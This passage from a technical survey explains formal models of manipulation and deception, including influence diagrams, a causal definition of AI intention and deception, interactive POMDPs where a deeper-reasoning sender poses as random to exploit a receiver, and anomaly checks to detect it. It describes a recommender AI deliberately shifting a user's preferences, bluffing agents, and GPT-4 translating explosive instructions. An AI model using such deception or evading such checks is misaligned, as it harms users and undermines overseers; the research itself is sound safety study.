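A model can represent manipulation only if it relaxes at least one of the premises about how the person reasons or what she knows of the AI's policy. The simplest change is to let her sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting.

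A rational user gets 4 on average with either document. The user in this model makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, because she chooses each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff. With the summary, she compares 4 with 0 and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 7 with 0 half the time and 1 with 0 the other half, and gets about 3.86 on average. The manual's extra information is free but lowers her average payoff, so an assistant that shares her goals would show her the summary.

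Even an assistant that shares the user's goals may have reason to mislead her. Suppose she is choosing between two similar machines, and the assistant is trying to learn which of two very different kinds she prefers, so that it can choose for her later. It can make one of the machines look like the other kind and see which she picks. This works only if she believes what the assistant shows her and picks the machine she likes better.

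*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies people who have all the facts but rely on others to interpret them. An investor knows that an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considered every probability of success equally likely. In fact, the same probability applies to all the entrepreneur's companies, so she should estimate a 4/7 chance, or 57 per cent, that the next one will succeed. A persuader who wants her to invest suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count. That raises her estimate to 80 per cent.

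She adopts whichever interpretation makes the known record more likely:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta \approx 0.017 \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta \approx 0.083$$

The false interpretation, on the right, fits five times better than the true one, so she accepts it. She mistakenly ignores both how plausible such a change was to begin with and the fact that the persuader chose his story after seeing the results. If she had given this particular change a 2 per cent probability beforehand, the record would have raised it to only about 9 per cent.

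The inequality no longer rules out a loss for her. Suppose investing earns her 1 if the company succeeds and costs her 2 if it fails. She expects to gain 0.4, but the chance of success is 57 per cent, so she loses 0.29 on average. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into the benefit of learning the true model and the effect of switching from the true model to the persuader's. This investor already had the true model, so the whole effect comes from the switch, which is due to the persuader's framing.

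Persuaders in this model face a trade-off, because an interpretation that makes the record look unsurprising also gives her less reason to change her mind. Competition pushes them towards such interpretations. In the extreme case, a rival could claim that the record was bound to turn out as it did, which fits perfectly and returns her to her initial estimate of 50 per cent. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies competitors who can also reveal new variables. The receiver eventually reaches the truth if some competitor always gains by exposing each remaining false link in a causal story.

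The people in Ettinger and Jehiel's model know how others behave on average but not how they behave in each situation. In one example, manipulative people slightly dislike looking others in the eye, and everyone else slightly enjoys it. When nothing is at stake, only the people who enjoy it make eye contact. When a woman can grant a favour, everyone does. She keeps one overall record for each type of person and doesn't separate the two situations. Suppose, for illustration, that half of people are manipulative and a favour is at stake in a fifth of encounters. After someone looks her in the eye, she estimates the probability that he is not manipulative as

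$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

This figure is correct across all encounters, but the true figure is 0.5 when a favour is at stake. If she requires a probability of at least 0.7, she grants the favour to everyone who asks. More experience won't correct her, because her record is accurate.

Ettinger and Jehiel base this on what psychologists call the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to underrate how much a situation explains someone's behaviour. They cite a 1977 experiment in which some participants made up difficult quiz questions for others to answer. The answerers rated themselves below the questioners, ignoring that the questioners had drawn on their own specialist knowledge.

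The models relax different assumptions, and not all of them permit manipulation.

| Model | Assumption it relaxes | Does it allow manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Preferences are fixed | Not necessarily, since preferences can change without a mistake |
| Garber and colleagues, rational person | The person knows everything the AI knows | No |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, error-prone person | The person always takes her best action | Yes, if the AI gains from her errors |
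| Guo and Spiess, naive reader | The person allows for how the AI selects information | Yes |
| Schwartzstein and Sunderam | The person judges interpretations by their prior plausibility and allows for the persuader's choice | Yes |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | The person knows the other side's policy in each situation | Yes |

Apart from Carroll's, these models keep the person's payoffs fixed, so the modeller can calculate how much worse off the investor is. But the modeller also has to decide which mistakes the investor makes. In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, for example, the result depends on which situations she groups together, and the model takes that grouping as given. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) says a possible next step is to explain where such groupings come from.

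## Multi-agent influence diagrams and a bluff between two agents

The Allies' fake army in the Thames Estuary worked because the Germans could see it but not the real plan. A model of deception has to record what each agent sees, controls and gains from. A *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, records this in a graph. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced MAIDs in 2001 as an efficient way to represent and solve games. Later researchers gave the graph's arrows a causal meaning and used the diagrams to define intention and deception for AI systems.

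### A war game as a graph

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has three kinds of node. *Chance nodes* represent facts that no agent controls. Each *decision node* represents a choice by one agent, and each *utility node* represents part of one agent's payoff. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that its value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means that the agent sees the value of the node where the arrow starts before choosing.

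*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and knows which. It either defends or retreats. The attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and then attacks or holds back. The defender gets 2 if the attacker holds back. It also gets 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

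| Node | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Chance | Nothing |
| Defend or retreat | Defender's decision | Strength |
| Attack or hold back | Attacker's decision | Defend or retreat |
| Defender's payoff | Utility | Strength and both decisions |
| Attacker's payoff | Utility | Strength and the attacker's decision |

A *decision rule* gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might see. Once both agents have a rule, the probability of any course of events is a product with one factor per node. For strength $x$, defender's action $d$ and attacker's action $a$, it is

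$$P(x,d,a) = P(x)\;\pi_{\text{def}}(d\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{att}}(a\mid d)$$

The last factor does not contain $x$, because no arrow runs from the defender's strength to the attacker's decision. Leaving out irrelevant arrows keeps the description short. A game tree, by contrast, lists every sequence of moves, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of agents (*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, 2011).

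### Why the weak defender bluffs

Suppose the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender then gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. A strong one gets 3 by defending and 0 by retreating. Seeing a defence tells the attacker nothing new, so it still thinks the defender is strong with probability 0.9. Its expected payoff is 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call it a *pooling* equilibrium because both types of defender act alike.

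On average the defender gets 2.9 and the attacker 0.9. If weak defenders honestly retreated, the averages would be 2.8 and 1.

The game has another pooling equilibrium, in which every defender retreats and the attacker would attack any that defended. This is a Nash equilibrium, but an implausible one. A weak defender already gets 3 by retreating, the most it can ever get, so only a strong one could gain by defending, and the attacker has no reason to attack a strong defender.

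### Forcing a retreat

The arrows in a MAID need only describe statistical dependence. In a *causal game*, Hammond and colleagues require them to describe causes, so that a modeller can work out what happens when someone outside the game changes a node. For example, if defenders are honest, a retreat is evidence of weakness, but it stops being evidence of weakness if a general orders every defender to retreat.

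The effect of an intervention also depends on whether the agents know about it. To represent this, Hammond and colleagues give each node an extra parent that holds the decision rule if the node is a decision, or the probability distribution if it is not. Further arrows show which of these rules and distributions an agent takes into account when it picks its own rule. The attacker can respond to a change in the defender's rule by picking a new rule of its own, but a change to the defender's action alone leaves the attacker's rule as it was.

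Suppose the general's order applies to the equilibrium in which everyone defends. An attacker who has not heard of the order keeps its old rule and attacks everyone, so its average payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.1. An attacker who knows about the order ignores the retreat and attacks nobody, so it still gets 0.9. The defender is forced to retreat in both cases, but it gets 0.1 in the first and 2.1 in the second.

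The answer can also depend on the equilibrium. In the equilibrium where everyone retreats anyway, a secret order to retreat changes nothing. Hammond and colleagues therefore evaluate such questions over all the equilibria of a game. In their main example, a firm sees whether a job applicant went to university but not whether she is hard-working or lazy, which are equally likely. A job is worth 5 to her, and university costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. If someone sends her to university without the firm's knowledge, her expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on how the firm treats graduates in that equilibrium. If a lottery allocates university places and the firm knows this, it learns nothing from a degree. It then hires everyone, and her expected payoff is 4.25.

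### Intention, belief and deception

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good as the action it chose. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

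Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's payoff. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y=Y_\pi}\big]$$

where the subscript means that $Y$ takes the values it would have had under $\pi$. The set of outcomes, and the set of circumstances in which they are guaranteed, must both be as small as possible. This keeps side effects like the car out of $Y$.

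In the war game, the bluffing policy earns the defender 2.9 and the honest policy earns 2.8. If the attacker were guaranteed to hold back against weak defenders, the honest policy would earn 3, which is more than bluffing earns, so the defender intends the attacker to hold back. It intends this only when it is weak, because a strong defender acts the same under both policies.

Sahbane and colleagues take their definition of deception from Ward and others. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing it was false.

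A weak defender who defends deceives the attacker into believing that it is strong. The test above showed that the defender intends the attacker to hold back. The attacker does hold back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. So the attacker believes that the defender is strong, which is false. The defender has seen that it is weak and does not believe that it is strong. All the conditions for deception hold, and this happens in one game out of ten.

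The behavioural definition of belief gives an odd result when applied literally to the defender. The defender acts the same way regardless of what it observes about its strength, defending in every case, so its behaviour never depends on whether it is strong. By this definition, even a strong defender does not believe that it is strong. This causes no problem here, because nobody has a false belief when the defender is strong, but it shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to what a bluffer believes.

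The result also conflicts with the work on rational players. The attacker knows the defender's policy, reasons correctly and assigns the right probability, 0.9, to the defender being strong. Ettinger and Jehiel would say that nobody can deceive such a player, and Emmons and colleagues would call the defender's behaviour interference. The disagreement arises because, under the behavioural definition, an attacker who assigns a probability of 0.9 to strength simply believes that the defender is strong, and that belief is false one time in ten. The bluff is therefore deception under Ward's definition, but it is not manipulation in the sense of exploiting a mistake.

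The definition also does not require harm. Cen's horror fan ignores comedies she likes so that the platform will treat her as someone who likes only horror. She would click on those comedies if the platform were going to send her the horror feed anyway, so she intends the platform's decision to send it. She therefore deceives the platform, even though both of them gain.

### Tests on trained systems

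The test for intention requires knowing the agent's beliefs and goals, which are hard to read from an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and changes its policy only when it strictly gains.

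They apply the behavioural version to experiments by other researchers on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on the normal levels carried on to the end even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been heading there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

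Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. According to the test, it had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of this result is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

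Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. The added sentence may have told GPT-4 what the text was about or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than fix one outcome, which is a general difficulty with interventions made of words. These demonstrations use individual conversations, so they don't show how often the test gives the right answer.

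Sahbane and colleagues compared two methods for reducing deception in the war game and in a betting game. In the betting game, a signaller knows a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and a target bets on what it is after seeing the signaller's report. The signaller normally gains when the bet is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next number, with 0 following 2.

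One method, *path-specific objectives*, removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller cannot learn to influence the target. The other method, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be safe. It looks for policies that earn more, checks them against the definition of deception in every possible circumstance, and adopts only those that pass.

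| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest payoff | Honest, best honest payoff |

In the betting game, the signaller can earn a payoff only by influencing the target. Without the arrow, the signaller's reports carry no information, and the target is right a third of the time. With the deceptive signaller, it was right nine times out of ten, so preventing all influence left the target worse off than the deception did.

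Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. Both games last one step, and checking every circumstance could become impractical in larger games. The researchers also held the target's policy fixed and trained only the signaller, so the experiments do not show whether the safeguards would still work if the target adapted.

### A diagram for preference influence

The same tools can describe Bob and the conspiracy videos. Let $\theta_0$ be his initial preferences and $\theta_1$ his later ones. Now let him decide whether to open the app before the AI decides what to show him. The central chain is

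$$\theta_0 \;\to\; D_{\text{Bob}} \;\to\; D_{\text{AI}} \;\to\; \theta_1 \;\to\; U_{\text{AI}}$$

Other arrows run from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and from both decisions to both players' payoffs. Suppose Bob opens the app for three steps or not at all, and both players get 0 if he stays away. An AI that maximises real-time reward gets 30 for doing nothing and 100 for showing the content throughout. Doing nothing is worth 30 to Bob by his initial preferences, and showing the content throughout is worth −300.

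In a single-agent diagram, whether Bob opens the app is a chance node with the same probabilities under every policy, so showing the content always looks better to the AI. In the two-player diagram, Bob foresees that the AI will show him the content if he opens the app, so he stays away and both get 0.

The two-player diagram also shows how the outcome depends on what Bob knows. If the company makes the AI harmless and tells him, he opens the app, and he and the AI each get 30. If the company makes the change without telling him, he stays away and both still get 0. If it tells him that the AI is harmless and then secretly switches it back, he opens the app, the AI gets 100 and he gets −300. The last case is manipulation, because it depends on Bob being wrong about how the AI behaves. In the single-agent diagram, telling Bob about a change makes no difference.

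A single-agent diagram is enough to test whether the AI intends to change Bob's preferences. The AI's actual policy, showing him the content throughout, earns 100. Waiting one step and then showing it twice would normally earn only 10, but it would earn 210 if Bob were guaranteed to be a conspiracy theorist by the second step. So the AI intends the change, and it accepts a score of −100 at the first step to bring it about.

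Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its own payoff. An AI that earned a flat fee for each conspiracy video would have no such path through $\theta_1$. It would show Bob the same videos without intending to change him, and he would change just as much. A rule against intentionally influencing preferences would therefore not cover this AI.

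As in the shopping game, the modeller has to choose which preferences count, here by drawing an arrow into Bob's utility node from either $\theta_0$ or $\theta_1$. Under $\theta_0$ Bob doesn't open the app, but under $\theta_1$ the videos are worth 300 to him, so he does. A modeller could treat the earlier and later Bob as two agents with separate utility nodes, but would still have to decide which of them chooses whether to open the app.

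### Commitment as an intervention

The company's public promise of a harmless AI is a commitment. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) represents a commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule before the follower chooses hers. It also allows interventions that only some players can see.

The paper's example has the same structure as the shopping assistant's game. The leader raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to the action it would otherwise avoid. If the follower doesn't see the commitment, she plays as before, which can leave the leader worse off than if it hadn't committed. The leader's payoff is then 1 according to the paper's payoff table, although the text gives it as 2.

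Commitment also distinguishes the war game from Bayesian persuasion. Suppose only 30 per cent of defenders are strong. If all of them defended, the attacker would always attack, so weak defenders can no longer all bluff. In equilibrium, they bluff 3/7 of the time, which is also the fraction of innocent defendants that the prosecutor's investigation incriminated. Seeing a defence then raises the attacker's probability that the defender is strong to exactly 0.5, and the attacker attacks half of those who defend. The defender's average payoff is 1.3. If the defender could publicly commit to the same rule, and the attacker held back when indifferent, the average would be 1.9. The defender's signals are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.6 comes entirely from commitment.

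### Who supplies the graph?

All these answers depend on a graph, probabilities and payoffs that someone has to provide. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) observe in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited despite theoretical progress. Every model they review needs the players' utilities, which are hard to elicit.

In an example from Vonk and colleagues, one side threatens to retaliate if the other attacks, but may be bluffing. If the potential attacker can't tell whether the threat is real, there are two equilibria without randomisation. In one the threat is real and deters the attack, and in the other it is a bluff and the attack goes ahead. Adding a single arrow to the diagram, to show that the attacker can see whether the threat is real, changes the result. Only the equilibrium with successful deterrence then remains,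 once the modeller rules out moves that a player would have no reason to carry out. An analyst who is unsure what the attacker can see cannot say which model applies.

Another problem is that Hammond and colleagues assume everyone knows the game's probabilities, so the attacker knows that 90 per cent of defenders are strong, and the defender knows that the attacker knows this. If the attacker thought the figure was 40 per cent, it would attack those who defend, and a weak defender unaware of this would bluff and lose. To represent that mistake, a model must include what each player thinks the other believes.

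The most important number missing from the diagram of preference influence is the probability that a given video changes someone's preferences. It belongs on the arrows into $\theta_1$, but its value has to come from evidence about people. The test for intention has a related problem, because an observer's graph may differ from the one that best describes how the AI system represents its situation, as it may have in the C-4 conversation.

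## Interactive POMDPs: players who reason about each other's beliefs

A defender who bluffs has to guess what the attacker believes, and the guess may be wrong. In an *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*, or interactive POMDP, each player has beliefs about what the other believes and updates them during play. Unlike an equilibrium, the model doesn't require the players' beliefs to be consistent with each other, so one player can reason more deeply than the other and gain an advantage.

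### A player who cannot see the state

An ordinary POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the state and has to infer it. Its six parts, $\langle S, A, T, \Omega, O, R\rangle$, are the states, the actions, the transition rule, the possible observations, the probability of each observation, and the reward function.

The standard example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening for a growl. The contestant hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. If she has one move left, opening a door beats listening only if she is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left raises her probability that the tiger is there from 50 to 85 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent.

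*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) adds a second contestant who listens at the same two doors. Whenever either contestant opens a door, the tiger's position is random again on the next turn. An ordinary POMDP can include the second contestant only as noise, such as a fixed 10 per cent chance per turn that each door opens, so the first can't learn anything about him.

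Suppose instead that she models him as someone who opens a door once he is 90 per cent sure. Both have listened twice, she is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and she waits one more turn. He will open a door this turn if both growls he heard came from the same side, which has a probability of $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. Doors creak when opened, and 90 per cent of the time she hears correctly whether a door creaked and which one it was. If she hears no creak, her confidence falls to about 90 per cent, before she counts any new growl. If she hears a creak, her confidence falls to about 52 per cent, because the tiger has probably moved.

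### Putting the other player into the state

An interactive POMDP for player $i$ is $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i\rangle$. It differs from an ordinary POMDP in that $A$ contains the actions of both players, and each *interactive state* in $IS_i = S \times M_j$ combines the state of the world with a model of the other player, $j$. One simple model is that $j$ acts at random. A richer model, $m_j = (b_j, \phi_j)$, consists of $j$'s current beliefs $b_j$ and a *frame* $\phi_j$, which includes $j$'s possible actions, senses and reward function. Those beliefs may include beliefs about $i$.

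After acting and observing $o_i$, player $i$ updates as follows:

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, T_i(s,a,s')\, O_i(s',a,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, and $\tau$ is 1 if doing $a_j$ and seeing $o_j$ would update $j$'s beliefs from $b_j$ to $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise. Player $i$ starts from her old beliefs about the world and about $j$, and uses her model of $j$ to predict his action. She then works out how the world would have changed and how likely her own observation was. Finally, she considers what $j$ may have observed and how it would have changed his beliefs.

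The update leaves the frame $\phi_j$ unchanged. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that players can't change each other's models directly, which they say rules out "mind control". A player can change another's beliefs only by doing something the other observes. As a result, the framework excludes preference influence. If a person's tastes did change, an AI using this update would have to attribute her new behaviour to new beliefs, or to tastes she had all along.

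The beliefs can nest without end, since $i$ may have beliefs about $j$'s beliefs about $i$'s beliefs, and so on. Algorithms can only approach the exact update for infinite nesting, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a finite level. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the world and treats other players as noise. A level-1 player has beliefs about the world and about level-0 players, and each further level adds another layer of beliefs.

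The cutoff has a logical basis as well as a practical one. A player able to model every possible opponent would have to model one who was modelling her, and so would need a complete model of herself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A player with a finite level may meet an opponent who reasons at a higher level and whom she can't predict.

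### A buyer who hides her tastes

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses interactive POMDPs to study a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees her choice and how far away each fruit was, then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange. The buyer purchases one of them. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Her payoff is the value of the first fruit minus the distance walked, plus the value of the second fruit minus its price.

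The levels alternate between the players, starting with a naive buyer at level −1, who doesn't consider the seller. Each player assumes the other is exactly one level below. The paper's buyers make some random errors, but for simplicity the numbers below are calculated for buyers who make none. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5.

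If she is naive, she walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A level-0 seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges 9 for the next one, so she gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

A level-1 buyer predicts this inference and takes the apple at a loss of 0.5. The seller knows that a naive buyer takes the apple whenever it is worth more than 1 to her, so it considers any value from 1 to 10 equally likely. Its best prices are 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. She then buys the orange she wanted all along and gains 4.75, for a net gain of 4.25.

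A level-2 seller knows about this trick. At these distances, every level-1 buyer takes the apple regardless of her tastes, so the seller learns nothing from her choice and charges 5 for each fruit. In their simulations, Alon and colleagues also find that when the apple is very close, the level-2 seller ignores the buyer's choice and prices both fruits equally.

| Level | Player | Response when the apple is 1 step away |
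|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the orange only if it is worth more than 9 |
| 0 | Seller | After an apple, charges 5.25 for apples and 4.75 for oranges; after an orange, charges 1 and 9 |
| 1 | Buyer | Takes the apple whatever her tastes |
| 2 | Seller | After an apple, charges 5 for each fruit |
| 3 | Buyer | Also takes the apple |

If the level-3 buyer took the distant orange, the sceptical seller would conclude that she liked it very much and would overcharge her. Alon and colleagues find that she can attempt only minor deceptions, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. They suggest that the benefit of extra levels tapers off in games like this one.

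Scepticism also gains the seller very little. Averaged over all possible tastes, a level-0 seller earns about 5.41 from naive buyers and 4.99 from bluffing ones. A level-2 seller earns 5 from the bluffers, because their choices no longer contain information about their tastes.

### Twelve rounds of splitting money

The buyer and seller meet only once, but *ℵ-IPOMDP* ("aleph-IPOMDP"; Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies a deceiver who has to keep up the pretence over time. The players play an iterated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

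The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three types of sender, all at level −1. One makes random offers. The other two, called *threshold senders*, want to keep as much as they can, but would rather raise an offer than lose the deal, as long as they keep more than a minimum share, which is 0.1 of the unit for one and 0.5 for the other. The receiver's best policy against a threshold sender is to reject low offers until they improve. A random sender doesn't react to rejection, so she should accept whatever it offers.

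A level-1 sender can simulate her reasoning and takes advantage of it by posing as random.

1. It opens with a fairly generous offer. Threshold senders almost always start near zero. If each of them would open this generously 1 per cent of the time, and she considers the three types equally likely, her probability that the sender is random rises from 33 to 82 per cent.
2. She accepts, as she would accept anything from a random sender.
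3. It cuts its offers sharply. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with the same probability, so no single low offer is surprising from one.
4. She keeps accepting, because she sees no point in rejecting offers from someone who won't respond.

In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver thought the sender was more likely to be random than to be a threshold type. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

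The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only divides her belief among the sender types on her list, and none of those types has beliefs about her. The list doesn't include a sender that is generous at first to make her think it is random, and she can't add that type without reasoning one level higher. The deception is therefore manipulation, and it would fail against a fully rational receiver.

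Alon and colleagues require four things for deception. The deceiver must do at least as well by deceiving as by any other policy, the victim must form a false belief, that belief must lead her to a worse choice, and the deceiver must reason at a higher level than the victim. The causal definition used for the war game has no requirement about levels of reasoning. Alon and colleagues' definition is generous in that they count the receiver as a deceiver when she rejects a threshold sender's offer in order to get a better one, although that sender has no model of her that could be false.

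### Seeing tricks that are not there

A receiver one level higher would recognise the generous opening as a possible trick. But if she always assumes that the sender is exactly one level below her, she will suspect a trick even when there is none. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, a 2023 workshop paper, Alon, Schulz and colleagues paired players who reasoned many levels deep with simple ones who played at random. The deep players stopped trusting their partners and so lost reward. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports the same effect and proposes that paranoia in people comes from applying strategic reasoning to sincere behaviour, not from an inability to reason about other minds.

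In the ultimatum game, suspicion can lose a receiver money. A random sender offers 0.5 on average and doesn't change its offers after a rejection, so a receiver who rejects low offers to get higher ones later just loses the amount offered.

The size of this problem depends partly on which levels of opponent the model lets a player consider. A player who considers only the next level down has ruled out sincerity in advance. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, a player can consider opponents at every level below her own, so she could still think a sender was probably sincere and change her mind as evidence came in.

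### Checking whether any model fits

A shallow player may still be able to notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ℵ-IPOMDP paper, gives the level-0 receiver two checks, which she applies to every type on her list.

The first asks whether the sender's behaviour is typical of the type. For a random sender, this can be a comparison of frequencies. With $F(a)$ as the probability of offer $a$ and $\hat F(a)$ as the share of rounds in which it came up, the behaviour passes if

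$$|\hat F(a) - F(a)| \le \delta\, F(a)$$

for every offer, where $\delta$ sets how much deviation she tolerates. Threshold senders change their offers in response to rejections, so simple frequencies don't work for them. The receiver instead simulates many games against each such type and compresses each simulated list of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If the real list compresses unusually well or badly compared with the simulated ones, it fails.

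The second check compares the total she has earned with the totals in simulated games against that type. A second setting, $\omega$, determines which percentiles count as normal.

These checks can show that no type on the list explains the offers well enough, which Bayes' rule can't show because it only compares the types with each other. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular list of 12 offers, including one made up almost entirely of offers of 0.1. But most random lists are varied, and their totals cluster around 6. The probability that a random sender offers exactly 0.1 in eight of the 12 rounds is less than two in a million, and a total of 3 would be about 2.7 standard deviations below the average.

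If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, she concludes that she is facing someone she can't model and stops acting on her beliefs about the sender. In the ultimatum game, she switches to a *grim trigger*, refusing to cooperate from then on, even though this costs her money too. Alon and colleagues report similar findings in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In that game, the victim switches to the policy with the best worst-case result.

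The sender can simulate the receiver's checks, so the threat of them affects its behaviour before she acts on it. It still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and let her earn a plausible total. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. For most settings, deception was no longer worthwhile for the sender with the 0.5 threshold.

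A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the receiver is better off. If the sender and receiver earned 9 and 3 without the checks and 3.6 and 2 with them, the ratio would fall by 40 per cent, but both would have lost. Alon and colleagues simulated 25 combinations of $\delta$ and $\omega$, and some cut the receiver's earnings by more than half against the sender with the 0.1 threshold. Strict checks also flagged senders who really were random, so the receiver needlessly refused their money. No combination was best against all three senders. The paper is also inconsistent about whether higher values make the checks stricter, so its results give little guidance on choosing them.

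The checks can't identify the cause of a mismatch. A deceiver, a wrong assumption about how random senders behave, and a sincere partner who made a few odd choices could all set off the same alarm. A partner whose preferences changed during the game could also set it off, since every type on the list has fixed preferences.

Alon and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that a similar mechanism could monitor a large language model's output and flag replies that don't fit the context. A receiver in the ultimatum game knows exactly how an honest random sender behaves and sees her earnings after every round, whereas a chatbot user has no such standard for an honest assistant and may not find out for months whether its advice was good. People may also be slow to suspect deception. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research showing that people are generally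 poor at detecting deception, and a theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth.

### How deeply do people and AI systems reason?

Each added level multiplies the computation. If a player considers $M$ models at each level, then by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's estimate, a level-$l$ player has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, a level-3 player has to solve about a thousand. Even for a single POMDP, no efficient method is known if the game has a fixed length, and no algorithm can solve every case if the game has no end. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce part of the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but the player still has to compare the same number of policies.

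Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, and describe it as a hypothesis. The estimate comes from a model in which level-0 players don't reason about others, so it corresponds to roughly 0.6 on a scale that starts at −1. That would put the average person between the trusting seller and the bluffing buyer. But the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. Many people who would fail to notice a trick in an unfamiliar betting game know not to look too keen on a house they want to buy.

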